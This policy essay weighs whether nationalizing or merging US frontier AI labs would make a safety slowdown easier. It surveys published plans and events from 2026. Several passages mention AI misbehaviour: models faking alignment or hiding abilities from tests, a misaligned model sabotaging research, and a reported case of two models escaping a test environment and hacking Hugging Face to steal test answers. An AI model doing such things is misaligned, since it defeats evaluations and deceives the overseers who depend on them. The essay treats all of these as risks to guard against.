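The project is supposed to make AI safer by giving the merged labs a secure lead over China. They could use some of that lead to work on safety. Security matters most because a rival can catch up by copying the newest model, no matter how far behind its own researchers are.

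*Situational Awareness* also describes a case where this fails. The project's alignment measurements become ambiguous, and its leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner asks what they should do but does not answer. If the project's lead was what allowed it to delay, the theft has removed that lead just when the project needed it.

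Aschenbrenner would let whoever is in command decide whether to stop. No test result would oblige the project to pause, and he describes its director's job as "to build AGI, and to build it fast". He is confident that startups would handle such decisions worse than a government, but not that a government would handle them well. Since he regards the project as inevitable, he wants it to start early, so there is time to improve security and get a merged lab working properly.

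### How the forecast looks in late 2026

The federal government has become much more involved in AI, roughly on Aschenbrenner's schedule, but the labs have not merged. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that on June 2 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies' stock, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, had been warning other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

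In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to be led by the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

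An intelligence chief leading the government's AI effort is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. But telling companies to hire auditors is soft nationalization, and the labs remain separate businesses that compete with each other. Sanders and Trump both spoke of public ownership as a way to give the public a share in the industry's success, which had little to do with intelligence work. A shareholding would not by itself let the government halt a training run.

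Some people who want to beat China oppose a national project. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. In his view, America would not really have won the race if it ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028, so it could still come true. So far, Washington has increased its control over the labs without creating the single command he considered essential.

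### Gladstone's conditions for a halt

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a project built to win, and it also sets out conditions for halting the project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the national security company Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating how a government-backed project could work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators, and blacked out many passages before publication.

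Their main finding is that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. A researcher at one lab described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Data centers are also easy to sabotage. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack on key equipment at one data center, which had cost about $2 billion, would cost under $20,000. The data center's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. That weakness is cheap to fix, but others are not. Many components come from China, and moving their production would take years. Several teams had tentatively concluded that existing data centers couldn't be upgraded to the necessary standard, so the project would have to build new ones.

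Harris and Harris conclude that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs. They would put security before further progress and have intelligence agencies delay China's work from the start. If they are right about the spying, a merged project that measured its lead by comparing published models could badly overestimate how long it could pause before China caught up. But much of their evidence is anonymous. The public cases they cite, such as an engineer who passed Google's AI secrets to Chinese firms, show that theft is a serious problem, but not that China can copy every lab's best model.

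They also offer more evidence about Chinese intentions than the commission did. A Chinese state bank announced a trillion yuan of AI investment within days of OpenAI's Stargate data center project, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly collected some employees' passports to stop them from traveling. This suggests that Beijing treats AI as a strategic industry, but it is weaker evidence of a single state project to build superintelligence.

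Harris and Harris are as worried about officials controlling the project as about executives controlling it, because a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They model the chain of command on the control of nuclear weapons, where some commanders have limited authority to act quickly, subject to other checks. An AI project could likewise let security staff make narrow, urgent decisions and reserve larger ones for officials who answer to voters. Overseers would speak directly to researchers, because some labs use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems, and nobody would be allowed to use a highly persuasive model alone.

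The project would have to be able to halt development in any of three situations:

- security data suggest a serious breach
- technical data indicate that a superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions
- the oversight system is at serious risk of failing

Harris and Harris want these checks in place well before anyone needs them. They do not specify how many people would have to approve a major decision or how much evidence would justify a halt. They also hope that better intelligence about China would give the United States "the choice not to build superintelligence at all" if it looked uncontrollable. The lines that follow are blacked out, but the reasoning is probably that a government has less need to hurry if it knows its rival is far from success.

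The first condition is the hardest to reconcile with a race. A serious breach might mean that China had obtained the project's best model, so the rule would stop the American project as its rival caught up. A director who wanted to win would face enormous pressure to ignore the rule. Outside a race, a breach or sabotage would be less of an emergency. As Harris and Harris acknowledge in a note, a project that isn't racing can store its model weights safely and wait for a damaged data center to reopen, while a racing one may have to move its work to a less secure site.

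Their funding plan would also make a halt harder. They propose a public-private partnership because most of the specialists they consulted thought the government would run the project badly day to day. It would sit under the Department of Energy, which Hammond also suggested. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, and private investors would pay for making the models more capable in return for some of the profits. A long pause would cut off those profits. The plan also calls for "no-year" funding, which stays available until the project spends it, so that budget fights in Congress could not freeze the work. Congress would then lose one of its simplest ways to stop the project, withholding the next year's money.

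### Apollo and Warp Speed

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes an open, civilian national program modeled on Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organization RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They share the commission's aim of American leadership but think a Manhattan Project would be a poor way to achieve it.

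They argue that public distrust could hold back secret, military AI, as it did nuclear power. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons and fears about radiation held it back for decades. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of giant construction projects, since China is adding electricity generation five times as fast. Most of all, they reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology, so that the winner will be the country that uses it best across its economy.

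If Chessen and Martell are right about that, being a few months behind would matter much less, and a government would lose less by slowing down. They do not draw that conclusion. Their program has seven objectives, including heavy investment in safety and security research and careful diplomacy to avoid a militarized race with China. The others are wider adoption, useful civilian applications, alternative research methods, better data and more energy. None of the seven provides for stopping, and some would make stopping harder. If more hospitals, schools and small businesses came to depend on AI, more people would object to a halt, although they could keep using their existing systems if the pause covered only the training of new models.

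In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argues for a smaller project, modeled on the 2020 program that sped up Covid vaccines. He cites a workshop at which professional forecasters and AI policy experts doubted that the government could run AI development as it had run the Manhattan Project, because the talent is in private companies. Under his plan, the government would set goals and tests, coordinate compute, protect the labs from spies and fund a few ambitious research projects, while the companies would do most of the work. The goal would be an AI that automates AI research well enough to fit ten years of progress into one. Laye was "certain" that, with the right coordination, this would take a year.

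Laye's plan has no provision for stopping, although the vaccine program had one. Vaccine manufacturers could start production early, but regulators had to see clinical trial results before anyone outside the trials received a dose, and a vaccine that failed went no further. The tests in Laye's plan would establish whether the companies had automated AI research. Automating it could set off an intelligence explosion, and the plan has no separate test of whether doing so would be safe.

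## The case that a national project would speed up the race

Kuiken wanted the United States to plan as though China could surprise it at any time. This makes China's behavior a reason for an American project but leaves out how China would respond to it. If the United States put its best labs under one command, China might merge its own labs, spy harder or attack American data centers. A merger meant to slow AI development would then end the race between American companies but speed up a more dangerous one between two nuclear-armed governments.

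### Less racing at home, perhaps more abroad

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce racing much, even among Western labs. Competition also has some safety benefits that a merger would end. It gives companies a reason to look for flaws in each other's systems, to publish safety research so they look more responsible, and to make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

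The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson think it depends mainly on the size of the American lead, because a country that is far ahead can slow down and still stay ahead. Pooling the labs' compute should speed up American AI, and a longer lead could reduce racing later. But China might centralize too, and do it better. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic than several companies and produce fewer new ideas. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China would also have more reason to steal the project's model weights, and the US government might find it politically harder to pause a project it had founded to beat China.

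Suppose the leading American lab is three months ahead of its closest American competitor and six months ahead of China. Pooling the American labs' compute adds three months to the lead over China, but China responds by merging its own labs and gains four. The merged project is then five months ahead of China, down from six. Even so, it could pause for five months before China caught up, while the leading lab alone could have paused for only three before an American competitor did. The merger would shorten the possible pause only if China gained more than six months. A merger can therefore intensify the race with China and still allow a longer pause, although China would be progressing faster during that pause than it would have without the merger.

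Nobody knows how strongly China would respond. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes its AI research well before the American merger. If that is realistic, a merger would provoke less of a response, because China would already have taken many of the steps it might take in response. But the Chinese bank investment that Harris and Harris cite came within days of the announcement of Stargate, a project led by private companies, and Beijing may react even more strongly to one run by the American government. The timing is only weak evidence that Stargate prompted the investment, though, since a bank probably does not plan an investment that large in a few days.

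Hadshar and Davidson find the effect on the concentration of power easier to predict, and they base their conclusion on it. A single project would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing, or to force it to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government than several companies could be, because they would have to share the president's attention. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself, or secretly train it to be loyal to the group, and might then stage a coup and rule permanently. Good design could limit this danger. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could require it to publish its risk analyses and bar it from lobbying or investing in media companies. But a monopoly wouldn't need to sell access to survive, as competing companies do, so it would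 sell access only as long as the policy lasted. A very powerful project might also ignore its checks and balances. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing solution, though they accept that there may be one. They are also unsure how much a merger would add to the danger, because power might become very concentrated anyway.

Their best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", but they call its overall effect very unclear. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Their guess also depends on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a much greater risk of a coup in return for safer AI.

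That person would still need a reason to think a merger would make AI safer. Hadshar and Davidson doubt it would make AI much safer, because they expect China to race harder in response and think regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies. They acknowledge that they could be wrong on both points, since China may not have enough compute to keep up and good regulation is hard to write for such a new field.

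Hadshar and Davidson agree with Aschenbrenner that if a single project were certain to happen, it would be better to start shaping it early, but they don't think one is certain. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but the market could support two if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop. A government worried about national security could also work through contracts and partnerships instead of merging the labs.

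### MIRI's "US National Project"

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe what they think a "US National Project" would look like. It is one of four paths the world might take, and they discuss it because they think the government is likely to choose it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon.

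In this scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development. It might put all frontier work in one project or back a single company. It tries to keep other countries from advancing, speeds up its own work and aims for AI far smarter than human experts. It might seek a military advantage large enough for the United States to control AI development everywhere else.

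Other countries would have good reasons to be alarmed. The project might look like a program to build a powerful new weapon, and the US government might call it a Manhattan Project. American officials would also try to hold back AI development elsewhere, for instance by tightening controls on chip exports. Barnett and Scher think this could push China into an arms race or lead it to threaten sabotage.

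They rate each of the four scenarios on its risk of four kinds of catastrophe. "Light-Touch" is close to the situation when they wrote, with private companies and little regulation. In "Off Switch and Halt", which they favor, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack it. One of the four catastrophes is lock-in, in which a harmful political order, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

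| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

MIRI rates a national project as better than Light-Touch on misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, but worse on war and lock-in. It rates the risk of losing control as high in both, so these coarse ratings do not show that a national project would make misaligned AI more likely than competing companies would. MIRI's case against moving from private competition to a national project therefore depends mainly on the risks of war and dictatorship.

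Barnett and Scher concede several points to supporters of a merger. Besides being easier to halt, a single project could apply the same safeguards to all its work. Absorbing other labs could lengthen its lead and reduce the pressure to rush. Export controls and secure model weights would help it stay ahead, but would also help the world enforce a halt later. And if the project's leaders decided that their strategy was too dangerous, they could redirect the project to designing the technology for enforcing a halt.

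They still reject it, partly because so much would have to go right. They list seven ways it could fail:

- the American lead is too small
- dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states
- countries go to war
- the hardware or software reaches a limit
- the AI is misaligned
- the AI gives no decisive advantage
- the project's government fails, for example through a power grab

If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all.

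A merger meant to slow AI down could fail in fewer ways. It would not need a decisive advantage over China, and its supporters would probably welcome a technical limit on AI progress. If we again assume a 90% chance of avoiding each of the other five failures, the chance of avoiding all five is 59%. That is still not reassuring, and 90% may be too optimistic for some of them.

Barnett and Scher worry most that the project would rush. It would use AI to automate AI research before anyone understood how to control the results, and its developers might not notice that they had built a misaligned system, because an advanced AI could fake good behavior convincingly. A merged project founded to slow AI development would try to avoid this, in effect starting with the change of direction that Barnett and Scher hope a racing project might make.

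Even if the United States turned its project into one for enforcing a halt, the danger of war would remain, because it would have to enforce the halt on China too. To China, an American project with unmatched AI trying to stop everyone else's would look like a bid for dominance. The change could reassure China only if China had some say in the halt and could check that the United States was obeying it.

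### The Manhattan Trap

Some supporters of a race would accept these risks because they think losing to China would be worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes the assumptions behind that view as given and argues that they make racing a mistake.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The leader's military power would have to jump quickly. Otherwise, other countries would keep pace with their own AI or intervene before the leader finished. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since the leader could not dominate a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The case also assumes that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Without that assumption, the United States would have little reason to think China was racing.

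But China can make the same calculation. If superintelligence would defeat China's nuclear deterrent, an American project threatens the Chinese government's survival, and China has to stop it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. The rival would risk American retaliation, but might prefer that to certain defeat. They cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

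The United States might escape this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no rival to race. It might try to keep the project secret, but China could notice the energy use, construction, chip orders and movements of researchers. China might also leave the project alone because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the American project would have no lead to use for safety work.

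Better security does not solve the problem either. If China can steal the project's research, it can keep up. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack the project, and moving the work to a few well-guarded sites would make the project easier to destroy in one strike.

If the project survives all this and builds superintelligence, it might lose control of a system that, by assumption, can defeat the armed forces of a superpower. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the assumptions make it both more harmful and more probable, because AI would have to improve extremely fast to leave every other country behind, and methods for controlling one system might not work on its much more capable successor. Competition would also leave less time for safety research. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other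 Americans that the country had over China, so winning could destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version published in AI Frontiers, compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb. The bomb gave the United States enormous influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even".

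A supporter of the race could agree with all of this and reply that it is unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if they both held back, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side wants to hold back if it believes the other will. They illustrate this with payoffs like these, where a higher number is better:

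| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The United States should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

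This low threshold depends on the payoff for winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. If a government valued winning alone at 8, the threshold would rise to one third. At 9, it would be one half, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman chose their payoffs to illustrate the game's structure, and officials who expected to control both the AI and the country might value winning much more, even if superintelligence could be terrible for most Americans.

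Another of their examples shows how inspecting a rival could change a government's decision. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it stops, China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections cut the 20% chance to 5%, the same government would stop. A merger of US labs would not change the 20% chance unless it changed what China did.

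### Sabotage as a way to stop a rival

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI will face sabotage from its rivals before it succeeds. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and could escalate to strikes on data centers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in it.

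The idea of attacking a rival's data centers has gone beyond theory papers. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news report from September, covers an American expert's advice to launch targeted military strikes on Chinese data centers if needed to prevent a breakthrough in superintelligence. Chinese planners could apply the same reasoning to a merged American project. One person's proposal is not government policy, but it shows that at least some specialists take such attacks seriously.

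Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can find out what a project is doing and damage it before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence works because each side can retaliate after an attack. Barnett and Scher observe that the project therefore has to be secure enough to keep its models away from terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to see its progress and interfere. They think a project may meet both conditions while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

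A successful threat of sabotage would slow AI down, which is why MIRI rates the risk of losing control as lower in that scenario than under a national project. Someone who cared only about slowing AI might even welcome a Chinese threat to American data centers. But such a threat carries a high risk of war. A rival might also strike too early because it misjudged how close the project was to success or thought a pause was a trick.

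### Whether a rival could recognize a slowdown

*The Manhattan Trap* is about a project that races, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about a bid for dominance. A merged project that had stopped its large training runs would not be racing or seeking dominance. If Beijing knew this, it would have less reason to attack and, by the logic of the trust dilemma, a reason to slow down too. Otherwise, the project could provoke an arms race or an attack even though its researchers were trying to prevent one.

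China could learn a lot about the project's size. Besides looking for the signs that Katzke and Futerman mention, it could track chip production and notice when well-known researchers disappear from public life or stop publishing, which Barnett and Scher suggest as ways for the United States to watch other countries. A merger would produce most of these signs at once, whatever its purpose.

It would be much harder to find out what the chips were doing. Barnett and Scher list this as an unanswered research question, and ask whether monitoring a nearby power grid could reveal a training run. Even a good method for detecting training might not distinguish capability research from alignment research, which also requires training and running large models. A project that moved half its chips from capability research to alignment might use as much electricity as before.

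Testing the project's models from outside would not prove that it had paused. Barnett and Scher point out that developers can make a model perform badly on tests, or hide its abilities behind a password. Six months without a new model would not prove a pause either, because the project might be keeping its best work secret. China would also hear what American officials told voters. If the president had promised Congress to beat China, a private assurance to Beijing that the project was pausing would not be very convincing.

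Even if China could confirm the pause, the project might end it the next day. According to a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, Davidson raised this problem about the pause in *AI 2040*'s Plan A. A country that pauses capability research but keeps adding chips is storing "dry tinder", because it could quickly redirect the chips to that research if the rules broke down. A merged American project would make this problem more worrying, since one government would control both the chips and the decision to restart.

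The post suggests limiting compute, which would be easier to enforce. A merged project could turn off some of its data centers, and satellites or power records might show this. But the project would then have less compute for alignment and would be slower to restart if China kept going. This kind of slowdown would be the easiest for a rival to see, but it would give up much of what supporters want from a merger.

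A merger could make an agreement easier to verify in one respect. Katzke and Futerman argue that governments have verified arms agreements most successfully when the weapon was separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian technology. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. The frontier labs don't meet them now, because they also sell their most capable models to the public. If the government moved the largest training runs into a few dedicated sites, as Hammond proposed, inspectors would have fewer places to visit. Those sites would also be easier to bomb, so the arrangement would be much safer with inspections already in place.

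Without inspectors or idle data centers, a rival could probably tell that an American project was large, but not that it was slowing down. The arguments against a racing project would then apply to a cautious one as well. Its caution would still give its researchers more time to work on alignment, but would do little to lower the risk of war.

### Why the AI Futures Project chose a deal

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project was still interested in plans that relied on an American lead. In a guest post for the project that December, Marsh recommended policies that would help the United States reach either a deal with China (Plan A) or a government-backed American lead (Plan B), and called worlds with either plan "much better". One of the post's two main priorities was preparing the United States to coordinate with its adversaries, which would be useful even if the government had not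 yet chosen between the plans.

By July 2026, the group was recommending only Plan A, with Plan B kept in *AI 2040* as an alternative. Plan B's attacks on Chinese AI capability could lengthen the American lead without speeding up American research, which would help a slowdown. But China could respond with its own sabotage, which would do more damage the more the United States depended on a few large data centers. Plan B could then reduce the time available for a slowdown.

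The introduction to *AI 2040* gives broader reasons for preferring a deal. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down by itself to make AI safer. Even if the winner aligned its AI, a tiny group of people would control "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months and could use it to take over the world. Merging the American labs might give the winner a bigger lead, but it would not make the winner more willing to use that lead to make AI safer, and it would leave even fewer people in charge.

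Plan A is almost the opposite of a merger. The United States and China make their agreement in 2029, and AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and the two countries deliberately arrange for each to be able to destroy the other's AI compute. The United States gives up its lead instead of using it. In return, it no longer has to infer from power use and chip orders whether China is slowing down, and China can check on the United States in the same way. Sabotage remains possible under terms both sides have accepted, but each can look at the other's research before deciding that an attack is necessary.

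Plan A assumes unusually good American leadership. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to. *AI 2040* therefore depends on an American government that sees the danger in time and is willing to let competitors catch up, but not on Chinese goodwill.

Individual authors in the group give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, and their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy properly if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan describes in detail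 how governments would monitor and threaten one another's compute, but has no procedures for making decisions together. If the agreement did collapse, the chips that Davidson calls dry tinder would still be there.

These odds are a reason to have another plan, but they do not show that a merger would be a good one. If the United States merged its labs before approaching China, Beijing might see the offer of a deal as an attempt to protect an American lead. If the United States instead offered inspections first and merged the labs only after China refused, it would at least have tried the safer option, though it might have lost time.

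The government might also need both a takeover of the labs and a deal with China. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that a government worried enough about superintelligence to make such a deal would leave the technology to private companies. After a takeover, Chinese inspectors might have one American project to visit instead of five.

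## The case for government control without a merger

A government could slow several labs at once by giving them all the same rule. Suppose again that Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B and a year ahead of the best foreign project. If A pauses alone, B catches up after three months. If the law makes both labs pause, B stays three months behind, and both can wait nearly a year before the foreign project reaches A's level. A merger would not allow a longer pause unless pooling the labs' researchers and chips had first lengthened the lead over the foreign project. A merger would also require the government to combine rival organizations, choose who runs the result and perhaps pay the owners, and it would create the concentration of power that Hadshar and Davidson fear.

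The case against a merger therefore depends on whether the US government can write a rule that slows research, check that every lab obeys it, and keep it in force.

### Why Washington might stop short of a takeover

People who expect soft nationalization think a single project is unlikely, partly because taking over frontier AI would be much harder than taking over nuclear research was in the 1940s. Frontier AI has attracted more than $1 trillion of private money and employs tens of thousands of people, and some labs are closely integrated into much larger companies. To nationalize Google DeepMind, the government would have to buy Google's parent company or separate the lab from the products that run on its models. The owners would fight either plan in court and in Congress.

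Officials would also have reasons not to try. Since the 1980s, American governments have generally preferred private competition to state management, and many officials think competition is why the United States leads in AI. They might expect a takeover to cost the country that lead. They could instead get what they wanted for national security from smaller measures, and add another whenever the last one proved too weak. Washington has used many such measures in other industries:

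| Measure | Earlier American example |
| --- | --- |
| Officials stationed inside a company | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Government approval before a product goes on sale | Licensing of new medicines |
| Government choice of directors or executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| A majority stake | General Motors, 2009 |
| Purchase of the whole company | Conrail, 1976 |

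Some of these would help with a slowdown much more than others. An inspector could only report that a lab was about to start a dangerous training run, while an agency that licensed training runs could stop it by refusing the license. The agency could also refuse every lab on the same day, without owning shares in any of them.

Even an emergency might not lead to a merger of the labs. If a startup's AI made it easy to design extremely deadly viruses, the government might buy that one company, move its staff into a federal agency and ban everyone else from the same line of research. The rest of the AI industry would stay privately owned.

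This forecast gives much more reason to expect government control than a slowdown, though. It assumes that Washington acts mainly to protect national security and the US technological lead. A government with those priorities would not slow frontier AI development unless China agreed to slow down too. Soft nationalization could therefore make the labs more secure and more closely monitored without slowing them down. It could also end in a merger, because one of the stronger measures is to make the labs' most important teams join a federal agency.

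The labs probably need government help with security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report, which found that without such help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. The government could help several companies in this way if it was willing to protect more sites, though Aschenbrenner thought the need for this help was almost enough to make a single project necessary.

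### Washington's interventions in 2026

President Trump's June 2 order only asked companies to submit models for review before release. According to Lichtenberg, Trump had backed out of signing another, reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier. That summer, the administration acted much more forcefully. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

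Kokotajlo found the episode encouraging. He told 80,000 Hours that the administration had gone very quickly from condemning any licensing of AI to stopping a model's deployment, and that this showed a government can recognize a problem and act on it. The administration also took two frontier models off the market without buying a company or passing a new law.

But the export controls restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic could still build better ones. A ban on release might even speed up research, since a lab that can't sell its best model may have more chips free for research. The administration also had few public rules for restricting and releasing models, so a company could hardly predict what would get its next model withdrawn.

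In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for a more orderly approach. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The think tank IFP later put the number of signers at over 1,300.

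They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

The labs faced the problem a merger is supposed to solve, but they wanted government-backed guidance, with the same rules for every company and verification that each was complying. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. He also said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

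In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He was probably thinking of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The government could remove that obstacle by permitting an agreement or by imposing the limits itself.

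The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

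Congress may give the government control over the labs before any merger happens. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay Stanton covered, proposed letting the government block dangerous training runs inside a company as well as public releases. Unlike the export controls, that power would apply before a model was built.

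### A limit on research compute

Kokotajlo's rule that labs use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training would limit every lab's speed without requiring anyone to judge which models are dangerous. He guessed that it might slow progress by 25% or 50%. At three quarters of today's speed, a year of progress would take 16 months, and at half speed it would take two years. A lab that now uses half its chips for research would have to cut its research compute by 60%. Both of his guesses are smaller than that, presumably because labs would drop their least useful experiments first.

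He called these ideas "off the top of my head", and they are much less worked out than *AI 2040*. But the rule has practical advantages. Companies could keep earning money during the slowdown, and he expects prices to fall a little because companies would have more computing power to sell. He also thinks the government could start almost immediately, because checking whether a data center is mostly serving customers takes little expertise.

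His colleagues developed the idea a week after the letter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a complete pause, which the government could impose by requiring labs to use all their working chips for outside customers, leaving none for training. Once auditors were in place, the government could replace the pause with two minimums, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave a lab 5% for making its models more capable.

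It is hard to define which research counts toward the safety minimum. Most safety research also makes models more useful, and a lab knows far more than its regulator about which purpose an experiment serves. The AI Futures Project would therefore make labs publish the code and results of work done with their safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

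Labs might respond by keeping their best code out of safety experiments to keep it secret, and the results might then be of little use for understanding real frontier models. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, allow some exceptions for sensitive code, and raise the minimum only if the system was producing useful safety work.

If that worked, rules could provide one of the main benefits of a merger, a large shared pool of alignment research. In *AI 2027*, American companies have about 70% of the world's AI compute. A quarter of that is 17.5% of the world total, nearly as much as OpenBrain's total compute before its merger. A merged OpenBrain that used half its compute for alignment would provide more, 25% of the world total, and its researchers could use the newest models and all the code behind them.

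Another option in the post is to limit which models may help with AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A lab's newest model then could not work on its own successor, which would delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. This limit would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, whereas most of the delay from a compute limit would come early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for alignment research.

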